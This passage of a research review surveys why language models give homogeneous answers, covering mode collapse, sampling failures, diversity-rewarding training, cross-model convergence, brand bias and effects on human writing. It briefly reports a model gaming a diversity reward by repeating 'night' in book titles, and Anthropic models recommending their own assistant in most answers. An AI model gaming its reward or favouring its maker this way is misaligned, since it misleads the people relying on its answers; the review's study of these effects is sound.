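Adding probabilities to the simple request lowered the score for both models. Adding them to Zhang and colleagues' wording raised it by less than a point. The comparison isn't an exact replication, since the original method asks for five answers at a time. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method beats simple lists in their tests. Still, a user can apparently get most of the benefit by asking for a list.

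Asking for a list of answers lowers their quality. For another set of requests, Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers from a model picked at random from 18 open ones. Asking for one answer at a time produced about 14 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all 50 in one list produced 28, but the average quality was 3.7. Answers tended to get worse further down the list, and in a related test they were about a third as long.

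Changing the prompt also recovers only part of the lost variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes for stories, and labelled features such as the setting and the main character's name. They tried plain requests, requests that had the model collect ideas first, and requests for several different stories in one conversation. The last of these raised variety, but none brought the trained models back to the level of their base models. Larger base models told more varied stories, while larger trained models mostly told less varied ones. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that more capable models gain more from verbalized sampling, because a model that has lost more variety has more to recover.

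### What a model can describe but not sample

A model that can describe the alternatives may still be unable to choose among them at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52 percent. Newer models show similar patterns. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

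Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's answers to match the target distribution. Across five such tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model produced one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in one reply. The 0.03 figure is less impressive than it looks because the prompt had stated the target.

In a more informative test, on real opinions, they gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American surveys and had it answer each as 100 different people, described by age, race, party and so on. The error against the actual results was 0.46. In a repeat test, most of these simulated people gave the same answer all 50 times. When the researchers instead asked the model what percentage of the public would choose each option, the error fell to 0.22. The model therefore contained much more information about the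 range of public opinion than its separate answers showed.

A higher temperature can't fix this. In some of the tests, the model's first choice was over a million times as likely as its second. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied a further problem with open-ended text in 14 models. At each step of a story, the model's options still include many suitable next words, but they are mixed with unsuitable ones far down the ranking. Raising the temperature therefore lets in unsuitable words along with the suitable ones, and cutting off the bottom of the ranking removes suitable words too. Small losses also add up over a long text. If each of ten choices keeps 90 percent of the good continuations, only 35 percent remain available after all ten.

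To measure how much variety this hides, they used another language model to label which next words led to acceptable text, then sampled only from those words for the first two steps. The resulting texts had a diversity score of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff rule at a similar level of acceptability and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff. The variety is partly hidden because the model still gives the good alternatives some probability, but users have no setting that separates them from the bad ones.

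None of this shows that human ratings hid the variety. Jang and colleagues found the same failure in Mistral 7B, whose developer describes SFT but no RLHF. Its average error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the trained one. More training alone doesn't explain the failure either. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional words and pieces of code, but without instruction training, and it sampled about as well as its base model. The success of verbalized sampling doesn't identify the cause, because a model that became narrow by imitating two teachers would also be able to produce more jokes than it usually does.

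### Training on human variety

Training can also restore variety, and the methods that work give some evidence about why it was missing. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's survey answers to match the human level of variety. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring every model within 10 percent of that level on each survey.

Smaller amounts could do harm. On one survey, the model that began closest to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people before it recovered.

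The models may have learned this variety from the new data, so its recovery doesn't show that it was hidden. A model can also have the right amount of variety without giving the right answers. A model that splits 70/30 on a question has the same collision probability as a public that splits 30/70, so Skobelev and colleagues checked the fit to people's answers separately. In their other test, on programming problems, they measured variety among programs with valid syntax, which might not solve the problem. Anyone using the method on a chatbot must also decide whom the chatbot should resemble, and for poems or café names there is no survey to copy.

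Springer and colleagues tried to keep the variety of pretraining instead of adding it later. They trained small models from scratch on text with short tags for its topic, setting, characters and so on. During SFT, the models learned to write good answers for given tags, but the training barely changed which tags they chose. When a user asks for a story, such a model first writes its own tags, such as Baghdad and a character's name, and then writes a story to match.

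For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 percent of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the base model. Its average accuracy on standard tests was 62.3 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for ordinary SFT. Without the tags, the same model was hardly more varied than an ordinary one, so the variety depended on choosing a subject at random before writing. The main drawback is that a developer has to tag the pretraining text. Adding tags only at the SFT stage achieved much less.

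In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues tested the cause directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. With ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics, even though the number of stories stayed the same. The experiment used no ratings, so narrow examples are enough to narrow a model's output. The number of topics had much less effect on models trained with tags.

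### Rewarding variety

Other methods reward the model for giving varied answers. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, multiplies an answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from other answers to the same prompt. DivPO, a variant of DPO, trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is good and rare and the rejected answer is poor and common.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a third method, MoDA, and compares it with its own retrained versions of the other two. MoDA gives the model the same request six times, each with a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores the six answers. Each answer that reaches a minimum quality, based on the original model's answers to that request, also earns a reward for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The instructions don't describe the roles, so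 the model has to learn how to make them differ.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Variety of meaning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, same prompts as MoDA | 0.31 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.42 | 73.2% |

MoDA has the best average for both variety of meaning (over two creative and two scientific tasks) and general ability (over seven standard tests). But its training rewarded the kind of distance that the variety score measures, and it lost some quality in the scientific tasks. In the version that reasons before answering, variety on one creative benchmark tripled while quality fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

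An example in the paper shows how a model can earn such a reward. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have started repeating a word instead of a title. *The Night Fire* also fits the request poorly, because few lists of top books include it.

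Two variants of MoDA give some evidence about what causes narrowing. The one trained only on quality was less varied than the original model with the same role instructions, which fits the view that maximizing a score narrows output. The one trained only on variety was the most varied of all, but its accuracy collapsed when it answered in its roles. Jang and colleagues point out that rewarding answers one at a time makes repeating the best one the ideal strategy, so they suggest scoring sets of answers together. Preference matching and the reward correction by GX-Chen and colleagues change the objective in other ways.

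Rewards fitted to groups or individuals address the pooling of ratings instead. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. A model that fully maximizes the pooled score gives everyone A. If each group had a model trained on its own ratings, 60 percent of users would get A and 40 percent B. Two random users would then get the same answer 52 percent of the time, which corresponds to 1.9 effective answers. Each user would still get the same answer every time, because each model still fully maximizes its score. Personalized rewards can therefore restore differences between people who want different things, but a thousand people with the same taste who asked for a café name would still all get the same one.

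### Users who never ask

Variety that appears only on request has little effect on what most people read. Suppose a chatbot gives the same café name to the nine in ten users who ask in the usual way, and one of 20 other names at random to the one in ten who asks for something unusual. Two random users then get the same name 81 percent of the time, and the effective number of names is only 1.2. Users who ask for a list of names may also all get the same list, since a model can repeat a list just as it can repeat a joke.

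A developer could ask for variety on the user's behalf, either by having the chatbot write five answers out of sight and show one at random, or by changing MoDA's role number with every conversation. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead presents the model's normal behavior in the absence of a role as an advantage. This protects accuracy on factual questions, but users who don't supply a role get the usual answer. The tagged models of Springer and colleagues give varied answers by default because they choose their tags without being told to.

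Users create some variety unintentionally by wording their requests differently. Jang and colleagues gave four small models five open-ended survey tasks and found that rewording the question increased variety as much as multiplying the number of equally likely answers by about 2.7. Changes in spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Experiments that send an identical prompt many times may therefore overstate the similarity of the answers that different people get.

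## Do different models give the same answers, and are these the popular ones?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that models from rival companies share their most common answers. If those answers differed from one chatbot to another, people who used different chatbots would get different answers even if every chatbot repeated itself. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the Allen School (2026), the computer science school where Jiang is a doctoral student.

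### A hundred requests and a river

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper covers in detail, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure. In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

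Some answers matched word for word. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two groups on a plot, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 answers supplied by the original researchers. A river appeared in 90 percent of the answers and weaving in only 3 percent, so the second group is much smaller than it looked on the plot and the agreement on the river is even stronger. A revision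 of *Artificial Hivemind* from October 2026 describes the groups more cautiously, as "two visually prominent regions" of the plot. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so most of the others showed less agreement.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that two answers to the same request get high similarity scores even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and often a length. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored that high. The models do converge, but much less than a comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

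Another of the original measures shows that the models remain distinguishable. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if every model had its own distinctive answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable.

Neither paper compares the models with people, and people have also called time a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

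### The same tests for models and people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people as well as 22 models. Participants had to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork, write a chain of words in which each suggests the next, and name ten unrelated words. The main comparison includes only seven of the models, from different companies. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two participants' answers, so a higher number means more variety.

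| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were more alike than people's on every test, although a typical model scored about as well as a typical person for originality. Someone who reads only one answer therefore can't notice the similarity. Limiting the first test to one-word answers halved the gap between models and people, so part of the gap may come from how models write their lists. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised their variety on that test from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human level.

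Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for single words, such as the name of a tree, and counted exact matches rather than scoring similarity. There were 96 requests, and each model answered each one up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees, "hammer" 95 percent of the tools and "rose" 92 percent of the flowers. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent of the answers.

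The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, using psychologists' lists of what people name when given a category. At least the strongest favourites don't depend on the one-word format, since "oak" still came first in 95 percent of the replies when the models could answer at any length.

Models agree much less when they have to spread probabilities over a long list. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open models descriptions of travellers and had them assign probabilities to 300 American airports as destinations. Even Llama models of different sizes chose the same top five airports less than 13 percent of the time, and the researchers found similar disagreement about restaurants and products. This is a strict test, since two lists with four airports in common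 would fail it. Still, the result suggests that models converge most where one answer is an obvious example of its kind, as an oak is of a tree, while no airport is such an obvious destination for a traveller from Indianapolis.

### Facts and web search

The information that models give has become more varied over time. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, so their results don't depend on repeating one prompt. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers used the group sizes to calculate an effective number of distinct claims, with a formula that gives rare claims more weight than the collision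 probability does.

Newer models made more varied claims in every model family except Qwen. The best system, GPT-5, reached an effective number of 2,621, about 16 percent below the 3,110 for the first 40 Google results on each topic. The real gap is probably larger, because the researchers searched only for the topic's name and their sample captured less of the full range of claims on the web. Giving the models search results raised their average effective number from about 940 to about 1,600.

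Smaller models produced more varied claims than larger ones, but some of that extra variety may be error, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. The study also measured how varied each system's claims were, not how similar different systems were to each other. Two chatbots could each offer a wider range of facts than their predecessors did and still offer the same facts as each other.

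Wright and colleagues also checked whose facts the models repeat, by matching claims about particular countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of eight countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more, and the reverse was true for none. They asked all the questions in English, so the result may differ for someone who asks about French history in French.

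### Hits, market leaders and specialist brands

People may like popular things for good reasons, so popular answers aren't necessarily a sign of popularity bias. A fair test needs some measure of how much popularity is appropriate. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, based theirs on each person's viewing habits. They counted recommending hits as bias if the person preferred obscure films, but not if the person mostly watched hits. By this standard, a simple film recommender built on a language model was less biased than ordinary recommenders, which learn from what other users have watched.

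A language model can be less biased towards popular items than an ordinary recommender and still be very biased. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems* (2023) found that language models favour popular items when they rank a list, and that prompts which draw attention to the user's history reduce the effect. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) still found the bias. All these tests concern recommendations for a particular user. Someone who asks a chatbot only for a good film gives it much less reason to suggest a less popular one.

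Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, asked three AI search engines shopping questions of this kind in Italy and counted how often the answers cited each of 1,176 brands. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches, received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many citations as the average brand. Letting the engines search the web did not remove the bias.

Some popular brands may have deserved their lead, so Monaco and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They had models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under the real one, and rewriting its text made hardly any difference. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered three models ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The models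 recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A cautious shopper might well do the same, because a familiar name is evidence that a company exists and has customers. These experiments show that models favor real brands over unknown ones, but they don't show that models prefer the most popular of the brands they know.

Models often recommend a brand other than the best-known one, but they still tend to agree with one another, so many shoppers could get the same advice without hearing about the market leader. In a second study, *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026), 102 models mostly answered "Nike" when asked to name a brand of running shoe. When asked for a recommendation and then which one they would pick, they mostly chose Brooks, a specialist brand. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 categories. For example, the models mostly named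 Chrome but picked Firefox, and named Walmart but picked Aldi. The leading brand received 60 to 69 percent of recommendations and picks, compared with 76 percent of the answers when the models only had to name a brand.

This study also compares base models with their trained versions. Parikh gave each version a short list of brands and measured how likely it was to choose the common pick over the market leader, averaged over the 26 categories.

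| Model | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Preference training had the largest effect in all three, and it tended to favor brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. If typicality bias were the main cause, training should have strengthened the obvious choice instead. Preference training can therefore make models both more alike and less conventional.

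But the result is weak evidence about human raters, because language models supplied most of the preferences. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3, and Olmo 3's preference pairs also came from models. The brands also rarely appear in the pairs. In 260,000 pairs for Olmo 3, the preferred answer recommended the common pick three times. The models must have learned a more general preference, which then affected their choice of brands. The timing is also less certain for Olmo 3 7B, whose freely written answers changed during reinforcement learning instead.

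### Matching a majority and exaggerating it

For opinions, it is easier to define how often a model should give the popular answer, because surveys measure how many people hold each view. Suppose 60 percent of people hold view A, 30 percent hold B and 10 percent hold C. The table shows how three models answer the survey question when asked it many times.

| Model | A | B | C | Effective answers |
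|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the public | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Exaggerates the majority | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.2 |
| Exaggerates a minority | 8% | 90% | 2% | 1.2 |

The first two models both give the majority view most often, so comparing only their most common answers would miss the difference between them, as would measuring only variety for the last two, which are equally repetitive. Both the most common answer and the variety of answers are needed to detect whether a model exaggerates the majority view.

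A model can exaggerate the majority view without being biased towards it. If 60 percent of people answer A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C, a model that has to guess a random person's answer will be right 60 percent of the time by always guessing A, but only 46 percent of the time by guessing in the same proportions as the public. Training that rewards the best single guess therefore encourages a model to give everybody the majority's answer, even though each guess is reasonable on its own.

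Early research looked mainly at whose opinions the models matched. In 2023, Santurkar and others compared models' answers with surveys of Americans. Huang and colleagues summarize the study as finding a substantial mismatch between the models' answers and the opinions of demographic groups, which remained even when the researchers steered the models towards a particular group. A model could produce such a mismatch by exaggerating the majority view, exaggerating a minority view or spreading its answers too evenly.

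The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues, described earlier, are more direct evidence of flattening, because most of the models they tested concentrated their answers too much. But neither experiment shows that models usually favour the majority's answer, so the evidence for narrowing is stronger than the evidence for majority bias.

### Reward models and divided raters

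If human ratings cause the flattening, it should show in the reward models. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to questions from opinion surveys. Yang converted the scores to percentages with the same rule as in preference matching and compared them with people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with the PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

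The reward models differed in how well they matched people's opinions, but they tended to match the same groups best. Yang ranked 60 groups of Americans by how closely each model reflected their opinions, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. People from the South and people with less formal education ranked near the top. Chatbots trained with different reward models could therefore end up with similar leanings.

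Part of this agreement may arise because some of the reward models hardly distinguish between the answers. Such a model produces nearly equal percentages, which best match whichever group is most evenly divided. Several weak models would therefore rank the groups alike even if they favored different answers. Three of the seven reward models also came from one organization, OpenAssistant. The study measures only how close the models are to each group, not whether they exaggerate the majority's share.

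Jiang and colleagues tested what reward models do when raters disagree. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to 50 open-ended requests. Of these, 18,750 were ratings of single answers on a scale of one to five, and 12,500 were choices between two answers. Each answer or pair had 25 raters, who often disagreed. With that many raters, rather than the usual handful, the data show whether an answer has a middling average because most raters were indifferent or because some loved it and others disliked it.

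They then compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. A language model's score for an answer was the probability that the model gives that answer. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because any imperfect score will do worse on answers that people like about equally.

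The failure still matters for training. Jiang and colleagues report that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people on average like about equally. GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that a difference of even a tenth of a point can decide which answer survives if the KL penalty is weak. In that case, a model would lose good answers because of errors in the reward model, even though the raters had no common favourite. A better reward model would help with this problem, but where most people really do prefer one answer, it would only strengthen the effect of that preference.

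### Luck, shared text and copying

Separately trained models mostly have the same favourite answers for everyday words. The 105 models in the one-word census come from more than twenty developers, and they share even their second choices. When a model names a condiment other than ketchup, it names mustard 91 percent of the time. If early luck decided which answers became most common, the models' favourites should differ, as they did between Music Lab's separate worlds.

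Separate accidents would almost never produce this agreement. Suppose twenty developers each train a model that is equally likely to settle on either of two equally good answers. All twenty models would settle on the same answer about once in 500,000 attempts. But if nineteen of the developers trained their models on answers from the twentieth developer's model, all twenty could share a favourite that this one model had acquired by accident. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence against separate accidents than against a single accident that others copied.

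This kind of copying does happen. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were both trained on other models' answers and preferences. When GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tülu's base model favoured, preference training moved Tülu's choice 8 points towards GPT-4o's, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated Tülu's training answers, so it may understate or overstate the influence. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model can pick up the preferences of the model that rated its training answers, even on subjects that barely appear in the training data.

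The other main possible explanation for models giving the same answers is that they learn from the same text. All the developers train their base models on much of the same web, and these models already favour some of the answers that are popular after later training. Tülu's base model completed a sentence recommending a good web browser with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but completed a sentence about a well-known browser with Chrome in 10 of 20. What people recommend on the web evidently differs from what they mention, and a model can learn this difference before anyone rates its answers.

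Simple word counts don't explain the favourites, though. The models' most common answer was also the category's most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the census's 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers to the request for a vegetable. If models drew their answers in proportion to word frequency, the most common answers would have an average share of 12 percent instead of 63. The favourites could still come from web text. A word's overall frequency includes its use in recipes and shopping lists, while a request to name a vegetable is more like a quiz or a language lesson, where "carrot" may well be the usual example.

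A taste shared by human raters could also lead different models to favour the same answers, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect. In the census, heavily trained assistants from the large companies were closest to the common answers, and lightly trained models were furthest from them. Training on ratings could explain this pattern, but imitation could explain it just as well, and in the open models whose stages Parikh could compare, the largest step towards the common answers came at SFT. Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models were hardly more alike than models from seven different companies, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445. If each company's own raters and guidelines determined the answers, one would expect a larger difference, although the test was too small to detect a modest one.

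Some models have their own favourites. Claude Fable 5 named mango as a fruit and gouda as a cheese in all eight attempts, while most models answered "apple" and "cheddar". Luck, a deliberate choice by the developer or an unusual set of examples could explain such cases. The cause of a difference can also be obvious. Anthropic's models recommended Claude, the company's own assistant, in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15 percent for other companies' models.

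If models increasingly learn from one another's text, their answers should become more similar with each generation. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have moved towards the common answers over successive releases. Claude models did too until their fifth generation, when some moved away again.

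## Do people who use the models write and choose more alike?

Chatbots from different companies often give the same answers, but a user can reject a suggestion, rewrite it or ask for help only with the spelling. How alike users' work becomes therefore depends on how much they take from the model. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measured this in an experiment that also compared a base model with one trained on human ratings.

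### Essays written alone and with two models

Padmakumar and He hired 38 native English speakers with experience of writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer wrote three essays of about 300 words on questions from a New York Times series for students, such as which things are most important to learn at school. The writer worked alone on one essay, with the base model davinci on another, and with the RLHF model text-davinci-003 on the third. The researchers randomized the topics and the order of the conditions. They collected ten essays on each of ten topics in each condition, or 300 in all.

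Writers using either model could press the tab key to see five possible continuations of their text. They had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. They used the two models about equally, asking around nine times per essay and accepting a suggestion about 70 percent of the time. Roughly a third of each finished essay came from the model.

To compare what the essays argued, the researchers had a language model summarize each one in about seven key points. They then measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

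| Measure | Alone | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Essays written with the RLHF model overlapped with each other about 8 percent more than essays written without a model, a small but statistically significant difference. The base model had no significant effect. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the significance test suggests, because the test treats the 100 essays in each condition as independent. In fact, they came from 38 people, and the overlap between any two essays counts towards both essays' scores.

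The extra similarity came from the text the model contributed. The RLHF model's five suggestions at any one point were more alike than the base model's (0.20 against 0.11 on the same kind of scale). The phrases writers typed themselves repeated no more often than when writers worked alone, and writers' own key points were no more alike with the RLHF model than with the base model.

Users' work converges much less than the models' answers do, partly because a model makes two writers more alike only when both use its suggestions. Suppose two people writing alone make the same main point 5 percent of the time, a person's point matches a model's suggestion equally often, and two suggestions from a model match 20 percent of the time. If each writer has a 40 percent chance of taking the point from the model, both do so only 16 percent of the time, and the chance of a match rises from 5 to 7.4 percent.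 If each has an 80 percent chance, it rises to 14.6 percent, an increase four times as large.

The experiment can't show that ratings caused the difference between the two models, because OpenAI had also fine-tuned text-davinci-003 on example answers and built it on a newer base model than davinci, which dates from 2020. Many of the phrases that recurred in the RLHF essays restate the question, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports". Developers want a model to keep to the question, and both example answers and ratings can teach it to do so. Separating their effects would require a fourth group of essays, written with a copy of the newer model that had been fine-tuned on example answers but had not gone through RLHF.

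### Stories, brainstorming and autocomplete

A model can also make people's work more alike by supplying ideas instead of sentences. Doshi and Hauser (2023) studied this in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, with 293 people who wrote short stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, the published version). Another 600 people rated the stories.

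In *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean overview of this research, Lee (2026) reports that stories by writers who could get five ideas from a model scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. The gain in novelty was larger, about 10.7 percent, among writers who were less creative to begin with.

But the stories also became more alike, by 10.7 percent with one idea and 8.9 percent with five. These are percentages of the range of similarity among the unaided stories, so they don't mean the stories had a tenth more in common. The increase was only slightly smaller with five ideas than with one, as one might expect if a model's ideas resemble one another.

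The raters had little chance to notice the similarity, since each gave only about six ratings on average. People who rate chatbot answers for RLHF also can't tell when thousands of other users will get the same answer, so they can't rate it lower for that. Individual stories or answers can therefore get better ratings while the whole collection becomes less varied.

A study of brainstorming found a similar result. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) had 36 people come up with ideas using ChatGPT and another creativity aid. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the other aid, so merely having help doesn't explain the difference.

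AI suggestions can also make one group's writing more like another's. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes an experiment in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. Writing became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants' wording also moved closer to American usage. Descriptions of Indian traditions, such as the festival of Diwali, became generic. Raters who prefer American phrasing could cause this shift, but so could pretraining text that contains more American than Indian English.

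### The pooled estimate

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results. They found a small but significant increase in similarity among people who used AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of AI-assisted work would resemble the rest of its group more than a random piece of unaided work does about 59 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

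The result held up in sensitivity checks, and de Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to be published more often, doesn't explain it. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, writes that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in very open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The researchers found no strong evidence that the effect differed between these open exercises, writing and visual art.

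An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of variety of 0.863 standard deviations, or 73 percent when interpreted the same way. But it included only six effect sizes, so the newer, smaller estimate is more reliable. The earlier estimate's margin of error ran from 0.398 to 1.328, and the newer estimate falls just below that range.

Neither estimate is strong evidence about the effect of training on human ratings. The studies in the newer meta-analysis compare people who used AI with people who didn't, so the pooled effect reflects everything that shaped the models' suggestions. It also reflects the fact that many people got suggestions from the same source, which could make their work more alike even if nobody had trained the model on ratings.

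### Writing outside the laboratory

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Most of the texts are stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, articles from the American local news site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. The researchers gave each text a complexity score based on five features, including how often words repeat and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then measured how widely the scores varied in each month, starting in January 2018.

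A narrower spread means that texts are becoming more alike in complexity. They could still use different words and make different points.

Writing styles might have been narrowing for reasons unrelated to AI, so the researchers ran two tests. First, they compared the spread of styles with its trend before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, looking for a sudden drop at the launch and a change of slope afterwards. Second, they used a detection program to estimate the share of AI-written texts, then ran a Granger test to check whether that share in earlier months improved predictions of the spread based on its own past.

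| Source | Trend before launch | Sudden drop at launch | Downward change in slope | AI share predicts spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paper abstracts | Falling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Yes | Yes, barely significant | No |

The change in slope is the most consistent result. The paper and a press summary of it, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), also describe a sharp drop when ChatGPT arrived. But the drop was significant only in Patch, which is also the source where AI use didn't predict the spread.

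For Reddit, the prediction test is weaker than it looks. It predicts each month from the previous 20, but the data end 24 months after ChatGPT's launch, so only four of the predicted months have a full 20-month history in which people could use ChatGPT. Neither test includes a comparison group without access to AI, so another change after 2022, such as a different mix of people posting stories, could produce the same pattern.

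The detector also works best on texts that AI wrote almost entirely. If these texts resemble one another, adding them to a forum can make its writing more uniform overall, even when everyone else writes as before. The trends therefore show that published writing has become more uniform in complexity, but they don't show that people's own writing has.

In a controlled experiment, the same researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch. They gave neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variance of the complexity scores typically fell by 21 to 50 percent (a fall of 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation). But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their complexity became more varied.

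The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 87 percent of them scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Sourati and colleagues didn't compare the meanings of different writers' texts, but if each text keeps its meaning, most differences in content between writers should remain. Asking a model to polish a finished text may therefore make writers more alike only in style, while asking it for ideas, as Doshi and Hauser's writers did, can also make their content more alike.

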